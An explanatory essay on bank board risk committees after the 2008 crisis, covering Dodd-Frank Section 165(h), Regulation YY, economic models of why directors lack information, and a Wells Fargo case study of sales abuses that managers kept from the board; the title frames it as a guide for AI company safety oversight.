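# Independent directors and board risk committees after the 2008 financial crisis: the evidence, and what it predicts for safety overseers at AI companies

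## Independent directors, risk committees and what Dodd-Frank requires

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009, requires large banks in the United States to have a risk committee. This committee of the board of directors oversees how the bank measures, limits and reports its risks, but does not manage them. Congress believed that people from outside a bank's management would curb dangerous risk-taking if they were given the specific job of watching its risks. Researchers have since had more than a decade of evidence to test that belief. AI companies have more recently acted on a similar belief by setting up committees or trusts of outsiders to oversee safety, and the experience of the banks offers some guide to how well these may work.

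### Boards, independence and committees

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy, sets senior pay and answers to the shareholders for the results. Managers run the business from day to day. Most directors of a large company have other jobs or are retired, and they learn about the company mainly from meetings and the papers that managers prepare for those meetings.

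An independent director is a board member who is not an employee of the company and has no material business or family tie to it or its managers. A director who does not depend on the chief executive for a salary or contract risks less by disagreeing. But independent directors are independent only of managers, and they still have a duty to the company and its shareholders. A bank's shareholders can profit from risks whose worst losses fall partly on the deposit insurance fund and the wider economy. A board made up entirely of independent directors could therefore approve more risk than the public would choose, even if every director fulfilled their duties.

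Boards hand specialised work to committees. A typical public company has three or four, covering audit, pay, and the nomination of directors. The full board remains responsible for what a committee does on its behalf, so committees suit slow, technical work where the other directors need to trust the result but not follow every step.

The audit committee, the model for board oversight, oversees the company's financial statements, the internal controls over them, and the outside auditors who check them. Accountants prepare the statements under common rules (in the US, generally accepted accounting principles), and the statements mostly describe past events. A small bank that lends to households and local firms can learn much of what it needs to know about its risks from these statements, because loan losses and late payments appear in them.

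The board of a bank that trades derivatives needs estimates of what the bank might lose in future, which its accounts do not contain. One common estimate is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank should not exceed at a stated level of confidence. If a trading desk has a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at 99% confidence, and the model is right, the desk will lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not show how much more. It also depends on choices that the bank's own staff make, such as how many years of past prices to use and which positions to include. Supervisors prescribe some risk measures for calculating capital, but no general rulebook governs the internal measures that reach a board, and two banks with identical positions can report different numbers. A risk committee's job is to check that these figures are reliable, that they cover every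 large risk and that the bank stays within its limits.

Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) quotes Bert Otto, then a deputy comptroller at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, on how audit differs from risk oversight: "Audit looks back to make sure that controls are in place." Otto's staff had compared banks that weathered the crisis with banks that fared worse, and found that those that weathered it tended to have a forward-looking process that caught problems early. This is a regulator's impression of a group of banks, and it concerns a process rather than a committee. Robert Burns of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told the magazine that having a committee "with a certain name" mattered less than whether directors could oversee management.

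The committee's main contact inside the bank is the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who runs the bank's risk management staff. The magazine Bank Director described this arrangement at Fifth Third, a Cincinnati bank with $117 billion in assets that had employed a CRO since 2003. The CRO, Paul Reynolds, gathered data from across the company on eight categories of risk, summarized it in a monthly "dashboard" for the committee, and spoke to the committee's chair about every two weeks. The committee's five members were a retired chief financial officer of a travel company, a former US senator, a former bank regulator, an owner of fast-food restaurants and the head of a grocery chain. People in the industry disagreed about whether such a committee needed more specialists. One consultant argued that members need not be risk experts because the CRO manages the risk and the committee only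 gives direction.

### The diagnosis after the crisis

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member panel that Congress created in 2009, put much of the blame for the crisis on boards and executives. In its January 2011 report, it listed among the key causes "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many of the firms whose collapse would endanger the rest of the financial system. Four of the ten commissioners dissented from the report.

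Dodd-Frank had become law the previous July, so Congress had reached much the same diagnosis separately from the commissioners and had already acted on it. Legislators appear to have reasoned that if banks took excessive risks because their boards failed to oversee them, better-organised boards would prevent a repetition.

That inference rests on assumptions that the diagnosis doesn't establish. It assumes that boards failed because they lacked attention or expertise, not because they saw the risks and liked the returns. It also assumes that a dedicated committee will find out things the full board did not, and that its members will be willing to act on them against a management team that is usually making money at the time. Having a committee may also lead other directors to stop following risk, and it leaves its members less time for everything else. When Congress passed the Act, there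 seems to have been no published study showing that forcing a bank to form a risk committee would make it safer.

### Section 165(h) and Regulation YY

Section 165(h) of Dodd-Frank directs the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to make certain companies form a risk committee. The Fed then filled in the details in Regulation YY.

Section 165(h) now requires a risk committee at publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) with total assets of at least $50 billion. The Fed may extend the requirement to smaller publicly traded bank holding companies if it judges this necessary for sound risk management. The committee must oversee risk management across the whole enterprise and include at least one expert with experience of "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex firms." Congress left the Fed to decide how many independent directors were appropriate,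 given a company's size and operations.

The Fed requires only the risk committee's chair to be independent (*Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The chair must not have been an officer or employee of the company in the previous three years, or be an immediate family member of anyone who has been an executive officer in that time. The chair must also count as independent under Securities and Exchange Commission rules or, at a company with no listed shares, be able to meet a stock exchange's independence standards.

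The regulation calls the whole committee "an independent committee of the board of directors," but it does so in a clause that makes risk oversight the committee's sole function, and it sets no test of individual independence for the other members. On the wording alone, a bank could seat its own chief executive on the committee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is much stricter about audit committees, requiring every member at a listed company to be independent. Many banks go well beyond the minimum for risk committees, as Fifth Third did, so independent risk oversight is common practice more than it is a requirement of Dodd-Frank.

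The committee's job is mostly review. It approves the company's risk management policies, reviews them periodically and oversees the framework for carrying them out. That framework must include ways to identify and report new risks, assign responsibility for them, keep the risk staff independent, and tie risk management to managers' goals and pay. The committee must have a written charter, report directly to the full board, meet at least once a quarter and keep records of its decisions. At least one member must have experience with the risks of large, complex financial firms. The statute is slightly broader, since it doesn't require the firms to be financial.

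According to Bank Director, the Fed's first draft of the rule, from December 2011, would have had the committee set risk parameters for each line of business and ensure that deficiencies were corrected promptly. The rule now in force instead makes the CRO responsible for setting limits and fixing deficiencies. It also doesn't expressly let the committee veto a transaction, so a committee that wants to stop one has to persuade the managers or the full board.

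Regulation YY requires the company to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO). Summaries of Dodd-Frank often credit the post to the Act, but Section 165(h) does not mention it. The CRO oversees the setting of risk limits across the company, monitors compliance with them, tests the controls, and reports deficiencies and emerging risks to the risk committee. The CRO reports directly to both the chief executive and the committee, so a CRO whose warnings the chief executive dismisses can take them to the committee, which must review the CRO's reports at least quarterly. The company must also set the CRO's pay in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of risk. However, the rule does not give the committee sole power to hire or dismiss the CRO, so the CRO's job may depend on the chief executive whose risks the CRO is supposed to report.

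### Thresholds and dates

The law originally applied in two tiers. Publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets had until 1 July 2015 to form a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion had until 1 January 2015 to appoint a chief risk officer, according to *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, by Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three fellow economists on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Under the version of Regulation YY in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the larger companies also had to meet the January deadline for the risk committee. Some banks, including Fifth Third, had formed committees years before the law required it.

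In May 2018 Congress raised the committee threshold from $10 billion to $50 billion, as part of a broader relaxation of bank rules.

| Total assets of the holding company | Original requirement | Deadline | Since the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $50 billion, publicly traded | Risk committee | 1 July 2015 | None, unless the Fed imposes one |
| $50 billion or more | Risk committee and CRO | 1 January 2015 | Risk committee and CRO |

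For holding companies with less than $100 billion, the change took effect the day the law passed, according to the U.S. Code. The $10 billion requirement had therefore been fully in force for less than three years. The same law raised the general threshold for Dodd-Frank's stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, while letting the Federal Reserve apply them to companies above $100 billion case by case. The Fed rewrote its rules to match in *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), which sorted companies above $100 billion into four categories of increasing strictness. The risk committee requirement therefore has a lower size threshold than most of what Congress imposed on large banks after the crisis.

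Regulation YY also goes further than the statute by covering holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets whether or not their shares trade publicly. A company that grows past that threshold gets about two years to comply.

The $50 billion threshold was still in force in July 2026, according to *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the rules, but it may change. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued in June testimony to the House of Representatives that fixed dollar thresholds catch small, low-risk banks that have merely grown with the economy (*Supervision and regulation*, Bowman 2026). In October, American Banker's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026) reported a plan to revise thresholds so that tougher standards would start at a larger bank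 size. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that by 1 December the Fed was still developing the proposal, which would adjust the thresholds every five years and cover regulations that belong to the Fed alone.

This probably could not do much to the risk committee requirement. For publicly traded companies, the statute sets the $50 billion threshold. Section 165 lets the Fed raise the thresholds for some standards on the recommendation of a council of regulators, but that power covers subsections (c) to (g), and the risk committee requirement is in subsection (h). On a plain reading, only Congress can raise the threshold again for those companies.

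### How researchers measure a bank's risk

Whether any of this made banks safer depends on what "safer" means, and the studies use several measures.

Share volatility, the most common measure of a bank's risk, is the standard deviation of the daily returns on its shares, roughly the size of a typical day's move up or down. It is easy to calculate for any listed bank, but it rises with good surprises as well as bad ones. It also reflects only the risks that investors can see, so a bank with a large hidden exposure can have a stable share price.

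Tail risk is closer to what worried Congress. In these studies, it is the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve or thirteen days. In a calm year, even those days may reveal little about how a bank would fare in a crisis.

Nonperforming loans are loans on which borrowers have stopped paying as agreed, usually measured as a share of all the bank's loans. The figure comes from the bank's own accounts and does not depend on stock market sentiment. But a loan made carelessly in a boom may not go bad for several years, so a low figure can reflect a strong economy rather than careful lending.

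All three measures share a difficulty, which is that an effective risk committee need not lower them. Taking risks is a bank's business. CLS Blue Sky Blog's authors point out that a bank may discover it had been taking too little risk and, with more confidence in its oversight, decide to take more. If the committee's job is to prevent *excessive* risk, meaning risk that does not pay for itself, then a measure of reward is needed too. The usual choice is the Sharpe ratio, the return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns:

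Sharpe ratio = (return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility

Suppose safe government debt pays 4%. A bank whose shares return 10% with a volatility of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, while a bank whose shares return 13% with a volatility of 36% has a ratio of 0.25. The second bank's shareholders earned more, but less for each unit of risk. The ratio covers only shareholders' returns and risk, and leaves out losses that fall on depositors, the insurance fund or other banks. It can also make the most dangerous strategies look better than they are, because a bank that earns a steady income by taking on the risk of a rare disaster will show high returns and low volatility until the disaster happens.

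## Why outside directors depend on management for information

Independent directors learn most of what they know about a bank's risks from the managers whose risk-taking they oversee. This reliance, or information dependence, matters because managers often have reasons not to tell the board everything. Outside directors also see less of what goes on at the bank than insiders do, and economists have tried to work out when the benefits of independence outweigh this disadvantage.

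### Why an executive might keep quiet

The best-known model of the problem is Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, a 2005 working paper that the Journal of Finance published in 2007. It starts from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and needs the same information for both jobs.

In the model, shareholders first choose a board that is either close to the chief executive or independent. The chief executive knows something about a possible project that the directors don't, and decides whether to tell them. The directors then give what advice they can and decide how hard to monitor. If their monitoring succeeds, they take over the decision about the project; otherwise the chief executive makes it, using any advice they gave.

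The chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also values being in charge. Directors who have more information give the executive better advice, but they can also interfere more effectively. The more independent the board is, the more it disagrees with the executive and the more reason it has to interfere. Once the board is independent enough, the executive stops sharing information. Shareholders who foresee this may do better to elect a friendlier board, which will sometimes let the executive choose their preferred project but will be better informed.

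Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that good advice is worth 2 to the executive and that losing control of the decision costs them 5. Suppose also that a board with no information can neither advise nor interfere. If *p* is the chance that an informed board interferes, the executive's expected gain from disclosure is

2 − 5*p*

which is positive only while *p* is below 40%. (At exactly 40% the executive is indifferent and may as well disclose.) A board that interferes 30% of the time leaves the executive with an expected gain of 0.5, so it hears the truth. If shareholders replace it with a tougher board that would interfere 60% of the time, the executive expects to lose 1 by speaking and says nothing. The tougher board ends up interfering less often than the friendly one did, because it never learns that there is anything to interfere with.

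The 40% ceiling is the value of the directors' advice divided by the harm to the executive of losing control, so it rises with the first and falls with the second. If the advice were worth 4, the executive would tolerate interference up to 80% of the time. Directors' expertise therefore also gives executives more reason to confide in them. A committee of retired executives from other industries may have little to offer the head of a derivatives desk, who would then have little reason to be candid with it.

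The argument assumes that the executive controls what the board hears. An executive gains less by withholding information when outsiders can easily learn about the company from other sources. Independent directors do seem to help more at such companies, according to research by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas that strategy+business summarised. The CRO's direct line to the risk committee also weakens the executive's control, but only if the CRO is willing to pass on what the chief executive would rather withhold.

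### Why directors might not look

Fluck and Khanna (2008), in *A Theory of Corporate Boards with Endogenous Information Collection*, also find that shareholders can be better off with a passive board, but for a different reason. In their model, the chief executive and the other directors all start without information and must work to get it, but people who share a decision tend to leave that work to each other.

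A company is considering a project that is equally likely to succeed or fail. The project costs more than half of what success would bring, so investing without further information loses money on average. Each board member can study the project to forecast whether it will succeed. With no effort, the forecast is no better than a coin toss, and each further gain in accuracy takes more effort than the last. Shareholders must pay directors enough to compensate them for that effort.

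As an example, the paper's formulas can be applied to a project that costs 55 and pays 100 if it succeeds, with a middling cost of effort (1, in the paper's units). With a passive board, only the chief executive studies the project and everyone else approves the recommendation. Shareholders do best to pay for a forecast that is right 75% of the time. With an active board of three that votes by majority, they do best to pay for three forecasts that are each right about 62% of the time, which makes the majority right about 67% of the time. One member's vote changes the outcome only when the other two disagree, so shareholders get less for each extra hour of any one member's work. After paying for the forecasts, shareholders expect to keep 3.75 with the passive board and about 2 with the active one.

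That comparison makes the active board look better than it should, because it assumes that shareholders can get directors to work as hard as shareholders would like. Fluck and Khanna show why this is difficult. A director who votes last, after both colleagues have voted the same way, should ignore their own forecast and vote with them. In the example above, this cuts the director's chance of voting wrongly from 38% to 33%. The copied vote doesn't change the outcome, since the other two directors already form a majority. But a director who expects to copy some of the time has less reason to study the project beforehand, and all three directors reason this way. Discussion before the vote weakens their incentive further, since each can then rely on more of the others. If the chief executive can gather information more easily and speaks first, the other directors do best to gather none, however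 independent they are and however their pay is designed.

In Fluck and Khanna's model, the chief executive of a passive board gathers more information because nobody else will. They distinguish this result from models in which friendly boards are good at sharing information. Some readers have taken the model to imply that managers will tell a passive board more because they know the directors won't look for the facts themselves. That may be true, and it would bring the paper close to Adams and Ferreira's, but it isn't quite the mechanism Fluck and Khanna describe.

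Direct access to the chief risk officer should help a risk committee if executives are holding information back. If directors are instead relying on each other and on the chief executive to do the work, that access may only give them more reports they won't read, and the remedy is to find directors who already understand the subject or have strong reasons to learn it.

Fluck and Khanna do find conditions under which active boards are the better choice. One is that directors already have the expertise to form a useful opinion with little effort, while the chief executive finds information hard to gather. Another is that the chief executive stands to gain personally from projects that are bad for shareholders. The executive's recommendations are then less trustworthy, so even a moderately informed director is worth having. Discussion can also make an active board the better choice if it improves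 the board's information enough, but for many kinds of director it would have to reduce the effort of gathering information by almost half.

The case for passive boards also assumes that shareholders can write a pay contract that gives the chief executive the same goals as shareholders. Fluck and Khanna acknowledge that where this is impossible, paying directors to gather even a little information could add value. This was probably the case at large banks before the crisis, at least where bonuses rewarded a year's profits on positions that could lose money for years afterwards. However, neither paper is about banks, and both treat oversight as a decision about a single project, whereas a risk committee mostly reviews limits, systems and reports over many years.

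### Whose interests directors serve

Even if directors knew everything that managers knew, their loyalty to shareholders could lead them to approve risks that the public would reject.

An imaginary bank has assets of 100, funded by 90 of insured deposits and 10 of shareholders' money. It can choose a safe plan that will leave its assets worth 102, or a risky plan that will leave them worth either 120 or 70 with equal chance. Ignoring interest, the money divides as follows.

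| | Safe plan | Risky plan succeeds | Risky plan fails | Risky plan on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at the end | 102 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
| Depositors receive | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Insurance fund pays | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Shareholders keep | 12 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

The risky plan is worth less in total, at 95 against 102. But shareholders prefer it because they expect 15 from it and only 12 from the safe plan. If it fails, they lose only their stake, and the insurance fund covers the remaining 20 owed to depositors. Depositors are repaid either way, so they have little reason to object or demand higher interest. A perfectly informed board that was loyal to shareholders would choose the risky plan.

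The board's choice also depends on how the bank funds itself. If the bank had 80 of deposits and 20 of shareholders' money, shareholders would expect 22 from the safe plan and 20 from the risky one, so the same loyal board would choose safety. With these numbers, the choice switches when shareholders' money makes up 16 of the 100. Capital rules can therefore make shareholders bear more of the loss, which better-informed directors cannot do.

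The example leaves out some things that make real shareholders more careful. A bank that fails loses its future profits as well as its present capital, and supervisors may step in before the gamble is complete. Directors also have reputations to protect. These factors reduce the incentive to gamble but do not remove it, and they have the least effect at a bank that is already in trouble and has little future profit to lose.

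Stronger oversight can therefore sometimes raise risk. Many studies find that chief executives with secure jobs take less risk than those whose incentives match the shareholders', perhaps because they value a quiet life. If the chief executive of the imaginary bank preferred the safe plan for that reason, a passive board would approve it. An active board, doing what shareholders elected it to do, would push for the gamble.

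### Why a good committee might leave risk unchanged

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by Ohio State University finance professor René Stulz and three co-authors, applies this kind of reasoning to risk committees. It argues that if a bank's board is trying to maximize shareholders' wealth, there is no reason to expect a committee to reduce the bank's risk.

The board of such a bank has in mind a level of risk that suits the business. Too much risk endangers the bank, and too little means giving up profitable lending and trading. A risk committee makes the bank's risk measures more trustworthy and keeps the bank closer to the intended level. Risk therefore rises if the bank was below that level before and falls if it was above.

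Suppose a board is willing to lose up to $100 million on a very bad day but suspects that actual losses could be twice what the bank's figures show, so it prudently sets the limit at $50 million. If a new committee examines the figures and finds them sound, the board can raise the limit to $100 million even though its tolerance for losses hasn't changed. The bank's true risk could then double because the committee did its job well. If the committee instead found that the figures understated losses by half, the board would keep the $50 million limit and the bank's risk would not change.

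On this account, a risk committee is worth having only when risk is too complicated for the full board or the audit committee to follow. Such committees should therefore appear first at large banks with complex trading businesses. They should also be more common at banks with little capital to absorb losses, where mistakes in managing risk are most expensive. A board with many financial experts might reasonably do without a risk committee and discuss risk as a full board.

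Banks may lack a committee for worse reasons. A powerful chief executive may not want the scrutiny. A board may never have learned that a committee would be useful, in which case a bad experience with losses might teach it. What happens when the law forces a bank to form one depends on which of these is true:

- If the board had sensibly decided against a committee, it gains nothing from having one, and may prefer to keep it as passive as regulators will allow.
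- If the chief executive dominates the board, they will probably dominate the committee too. Should the committee turn out to be independent after all, it may find an executive who was already taking too little risk for shareholders' taste.
- If the board had simply overlooked the benefits, the requirement could help shareholders, though the bank might use its better information to take more risk.

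The argument is persuasive about a board that serves shareholders well, but it makes the committee's success hard to detect. If a study found that committees leave average risk unchanged, they could be correcting both excessive and insufficient risk-taking, or they could equally be doing nothing. Stulz recognises the first possibility in interpreting the group's own results. A measure of reward for risk, such as the Sharpe ratio, may help distinguish these possibilities.

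Congress applied the original requirement only to publicly traded companies, which suggests it saw excessive risk as a failure of corporate governance that hurt a bank's own shareholders as well as everyone else. If that was right, a board that served shareholders better would take less risk. But if banks were more like the one in the example of the two plans, better governance would leave the risk unchanged or increase it.

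### What a committee costs the rest of the board

A committee takes up its members' time and can let the other directors lose touch with its subject, so companies have reason to form few. A committee that watched one business closely would also find it hard not to start running it. Microsoft's board has no committee for its cloud business, despite the money at stake, and JPMorgan Chase's has none for asset management.

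Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee?*, looked for these drawbacks in a large set of American companies. The share of all director meetings held in committees made up entirely of outside directors rose from 25% in 1996 to 45% in 2010. Much of the increase came around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the accompanying stock exchange rules, which gave such committees control of audit, pay and nominations.

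The worry comes from a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. An executive who sits on a committee can vote and argue openly for a view, but one who attends only by invitation can affect the outcome only through what they tell the members. Adams and colleagues explain that this gives the invited executive a reason to withhold or shade facts. The members also tend to resemble each other, and people who expect to agree have less reason to look for evidence that would persuade their colleagues.

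Adams and colleagues used directors' purchases of their own company's shares to gauge what the directors knew, since a well-informed director should buy at good moments. A 2016 working version of the paper used more than 30,000 company-years of data to compare companies that did more or less of their board work in committees made up only of outside directors. When this delegation was one standard deviation higher, the market reaction to outside directors' purchases was 0.36% lower over two days, and those purchases also did worse over the following six months. Inside directors' purchases showed the opposite pattern, as one would expect if insiders were keeping more information to themselves.

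Decisions seemed to suffer too. In their published study, Adams and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in committee meetings of this kind was associated with a 0.72% worse market reaction when the company announced an acquisition. They also estimated that the shift around Sarbanes-Oxley lowered Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost or book value of its assets. The estimated drop was 2.49% when they measured delegation by meetings and 0.45% when they measured it by the committees' stated responsibilities. The gap between the two estimates suggests that the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

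The evidence on share purchases is probably the strongest sign that committees can leave outside directors less informed, but it should be applied to banks with some caution. The 2016 version excluded financial companies because their boards have different committees and may work differently. The evidence also mostly reflects audit, pay and nomination committees, and a committee whose main job is to get information from managers might do better. And since only a risk committee's chair has to be independent, a bank worried that its directors would hear too little could give an executive a seat and a vote, though that executive would then help oversee their own work.

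### What the theories predict

These accounts lead to different expectations about which banks outside oversight should help and what a legal requirement should achieve.

| Main obstacle to good oversight | Where outside directors should help most | Likely effect of forcing a bank to form a risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Boards paid too little attention to risk, as Congress supposed | Banks that had no committee | Risk falls |
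| Executives withhold information | Banks where facts reach directors without the chief executive's consent | Little change unless the CRO reports candidly; possibly less disclosure |
| Directors don't gather information | Banks with expert directors, or with executives whose interests differ sharply from shareholders' | Little change unless the members are experts |
| Shareholders profit from risks that others pay for | Banks with plenty of capital | Risk may rise where capital is thin |
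| Risk is too complex for the full board | Large banks with complex businesses | No reliable change in risk; little benefit at banks that chose not to have a committee |

Only Congress's view clearly implies that banks forced to adopt risk committees should become safer, so a finding that they did not would be strong evidence against it. That finding would do little to separate the other explanations, which mostly allow for no change. Details about the banks are more useful for telling those explanations apart. If executives withhold information, banks should fare better when the chief risk officer has real standing, with or without a committee. If directors don't gather information, the committee members' expertise should matter more than the committee's existence. If shareholders wanted the risk, the banks whose boards served them most faithfully before 2007 should have done no better in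 the crisis, and quite possibly worse.

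## Wells Fargo: how sales abuses failed to reach the board

Wells Fargo came through the financial crisis in fairly good shape, and it met many of Dodd-Frank's requirements years before the deadline. Most of its directors were independent, and it had a chief risk officer from 2010. In 2011 it set up a risk committee made up of the chairs of the board's other standing committees, and this committee met 31 times by September 2016. Over roughly the same period, branch employees opened millions of accounts without customers' clear permission, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales abuses. The outside directors first heard that total in September 2016, when the bank settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney.

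The fullest account of how this happened is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by Wells Fargo's independent directors. Four of them ran the investigation with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, whose lawyers interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were judging their own conduct as well as the managers', so their account of events lower down in the bank is probably more reliable than their account of themselves.

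### Early warnings from the branches

Wells Fargo gave its division heads great independence, under the motto "run it like you own it." Carrie Tolstedt headed its retail division, the Community Bank, from 2007 and judged the division's branches largely by how many accounts, cards and other products they sold. Some managers called the annual targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Frequent reports ranked managers against one another.

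Some employees who feared for their jobs opened accounts without asking the customer. Others briefly moved a customer's money into a new account so that the account would count as a real sale. Each year's target started from the previous year's sales, including the accounts nobody wanted, so branches needed even more of these accounts to show growth.

The bank's internal investigators understood much of this by August 2004. One of their managers wrote a report showing that cases of "gaming" had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager explained that employees felt they couldn't meet their goals without cheating and feared dismissal if they missed them. Two other banks had reduced such dismissals by changing their incentives, and the manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its sales goals, which the bank abolished in 2016. The report went to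 the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several people in the retail division. A memorandum to Tolstedt that December described the work of the task force that had discussed the report, but it didn't include the report's findings.

Meanwhile, allegations of sales abuse rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

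### The division's own risk officer

Regional managers complained to the division's leaders, who mostly treated the complaints as bargaining over targets. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, went outside the division and told Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, that the goals were unrealistic. After Loughlin spoke at a meeting of her regional managers that September, Tolstedt called Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin. Stevens reported the call to him, and he thought the instruction "ridiculous." He added sales practices to the board's list of risks more than a year later, after newspaper coverage.

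Officially, such concerns went through Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's group risk officer. She reported directly to Tolstedt and had only a secondary, "dotted-line" relationship with the central risk staff. In 2012 Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, drafted material for the board's audit committee about a worrying rise in complaints and confirmed fraud. Russ Anderson objected that it made the problem sound "so much worse than it is." On another occasion she wanted to describe sales practices aloud rather than on slides, because regulators would read the slides.

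Wells Fargo's independent directors concluded that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had kept the number of dismissals from the board, probably because they wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms, not because they wanted to encourage cheating. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, so this is inferred from emails and other people's testimony. Their behavior resembles the theory of withheld information, in which a chief executive keeps quiet to stay in control. But at Wells Fargo the information had to pass through several people before it reached the board, and each had some reason to play it down.

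### Control staff who each saw a part

Loughlin could raise concerns with senior managers and the board, but he had no power to make a division change anything. In September 2012 he asked Tolstedt's staff to explain to a committee of senior managers whether sales pressure was producing bad sales. He and most of the others were unhappy with the presentation, which was full of jargon and contained few figures. When he later asked the division's head of human resources to discuss staff turnover, Tolstedt objected, and the discussion took place about eight months later. Annual turnover in the branches and call centers was about 42%.

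Other departments had facts that would have alarmed someone who put them together.

- Human resources had records on dismissals, complaints and turnover, but nobody there combined them.
- The employment lawyers measured the problem mainly by what dismissed employees might win in court. The cases settled over one 18-month period had cost less than $1 million in total.
- The auditors rated the division's checks on sales abuse "Effective" in 2013 because it was finding offenders and dismissing them. They approved its pay plans mainly by reading the documents, without asking branch staff how the plans affected them, and rated its culture "Strong" in both 2013 and 2014.

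The auditors didn't investigate whether dismissals were rising because the controls were catching a few bad employees or because the sales targets were leading more employees to break the rules.

The small sums involved also made the problem easy to dismiss. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, estimates that there were 3.5 million unauthorized accounts and about $6.1 million in wrongful fees, or less than $2 per account. Consultants to the directors' investigation calculated that removing the suspect accounts would have lowered the bank's reported sales per customer, which were about 6, by at most 0.04. Shareholders therefore gained little directly from the fake accounts, which makes this a poor example of a board tolerating a risk because it was profitable. Until 2015 many executives also believed that customers had suffered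 no harm, because they counted only fees and penalties and ignored the misuse of people's names and personal details.

John Stumpf, the chief executive and chairman, learned by late 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1,000 of the division's employees a year, or about 1% of the division's staff, for sales abuses. He took this as good news because he thought it meant the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only employees the bank had caught, and they were different people each year.

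### What the outside directors heard

Before 2014, managers never presented sales abuses to the board as a notable risk. Their February 2013 list of 17 large risks and four emerging ones did not include sales practices. That changed after the Los Angeles Times published articles in October and December 2013 about sales pressure and faked activity at local branches.

| Date | What executives knew or believed | What outside directors heard |
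|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | Stumpf and Tolstedt knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year | No warning from managers of a notable risk |
| Early 2014 | Loughlin learned in April of about 1,000 dismissals in 2013 | Sales practices were one of 19 notable risks, rated high and rising |
| February 2015 | Loughlin thought the division had made good progress | The risk had fallen from high to medium |
| May 2015 | Investigators had counted 1,229 departures for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014 | An investigation had led to 230 dismissals |
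| May 2016 | The ethics office had prepared fuller figures | The audit committee saw totals of 1,327 for 2014 and 960 for 2015 |
| September 2016 | The bank was settling with the authorities | The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011 |

In April 2014, Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee, wanted Tolstedt to tell the committee whether sales goals were causing bad behavior. She missed the meeting because she was called for jury duty, and she didn't present to the committee on the subject until April 2015.

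By then Loughlin had become more optimistic. In December 2014 he emailed Hernandez that there was a "good story" on sales practices, which he didn't think the committee would want to hear. Hernandez replied that the committee did want to hear it. Two months later Loughlin and the head of human resources advised against cutting anyone's 2014 pay over the issue, though Loughlin considered it a close call. He seems to have believed what he told the directors, but a chief risk officer with direct access to the board can still mislead it if the division under suspicion supplies most of the evidence.

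The Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank over its sales practices on 4 May 2015, and Hernandez asked for a full explanation at the next meeting of the risk committee. Stumpf told the staff preparing it to include the number of dismissals. A revised draft put dismissals at about 1% of branch staff, but the figure was removed during a call between the division and the bank's lawyers. None of the participants whom Shearman & Sterling interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had argued that the number was unreliable, even though the head of internal investigations had defended it with exact counts.

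Instead, the committee learned of 230 dismissals from one investigation, which began in Southern California and then widened. The investigators' total for 2013 and 2014 was 2,522, about eleven times as many. Directors felt blindsided even by the smaller number, and Hernandez questioned how the division had picked its suspects. The directors left the meeting believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in one region.

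### Whether the directors asked enough

The evidence mostly supports the directors' complaint that managers misled them at the May 2015 meeting. The directors had asked for a specific number, and the bank had it, but someone took it out. Their wider claim that they were kept uninformed is less convincing.

Sales abuses had appeared in the audit committee's papers since at least 2002, but in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, next to items such as embezzlement and expenses fraud, and nobody marked them as important. A director could reasonably have missed them in 2010, but had less excuse after the Los Angeles Times articles. The directors also went a full year after the May 2015 meeting without the total they had requested, although the bank had hired outside consultants and the board spent most of its October 2015 meeting on sales practices. The better figures that reached the audit committee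 in May and July 2016 showed 2,770 dismissals and resignations in less than two and a half years. The settlements that September revealed the scale over five years, but the committee had already seen four-figure totals.

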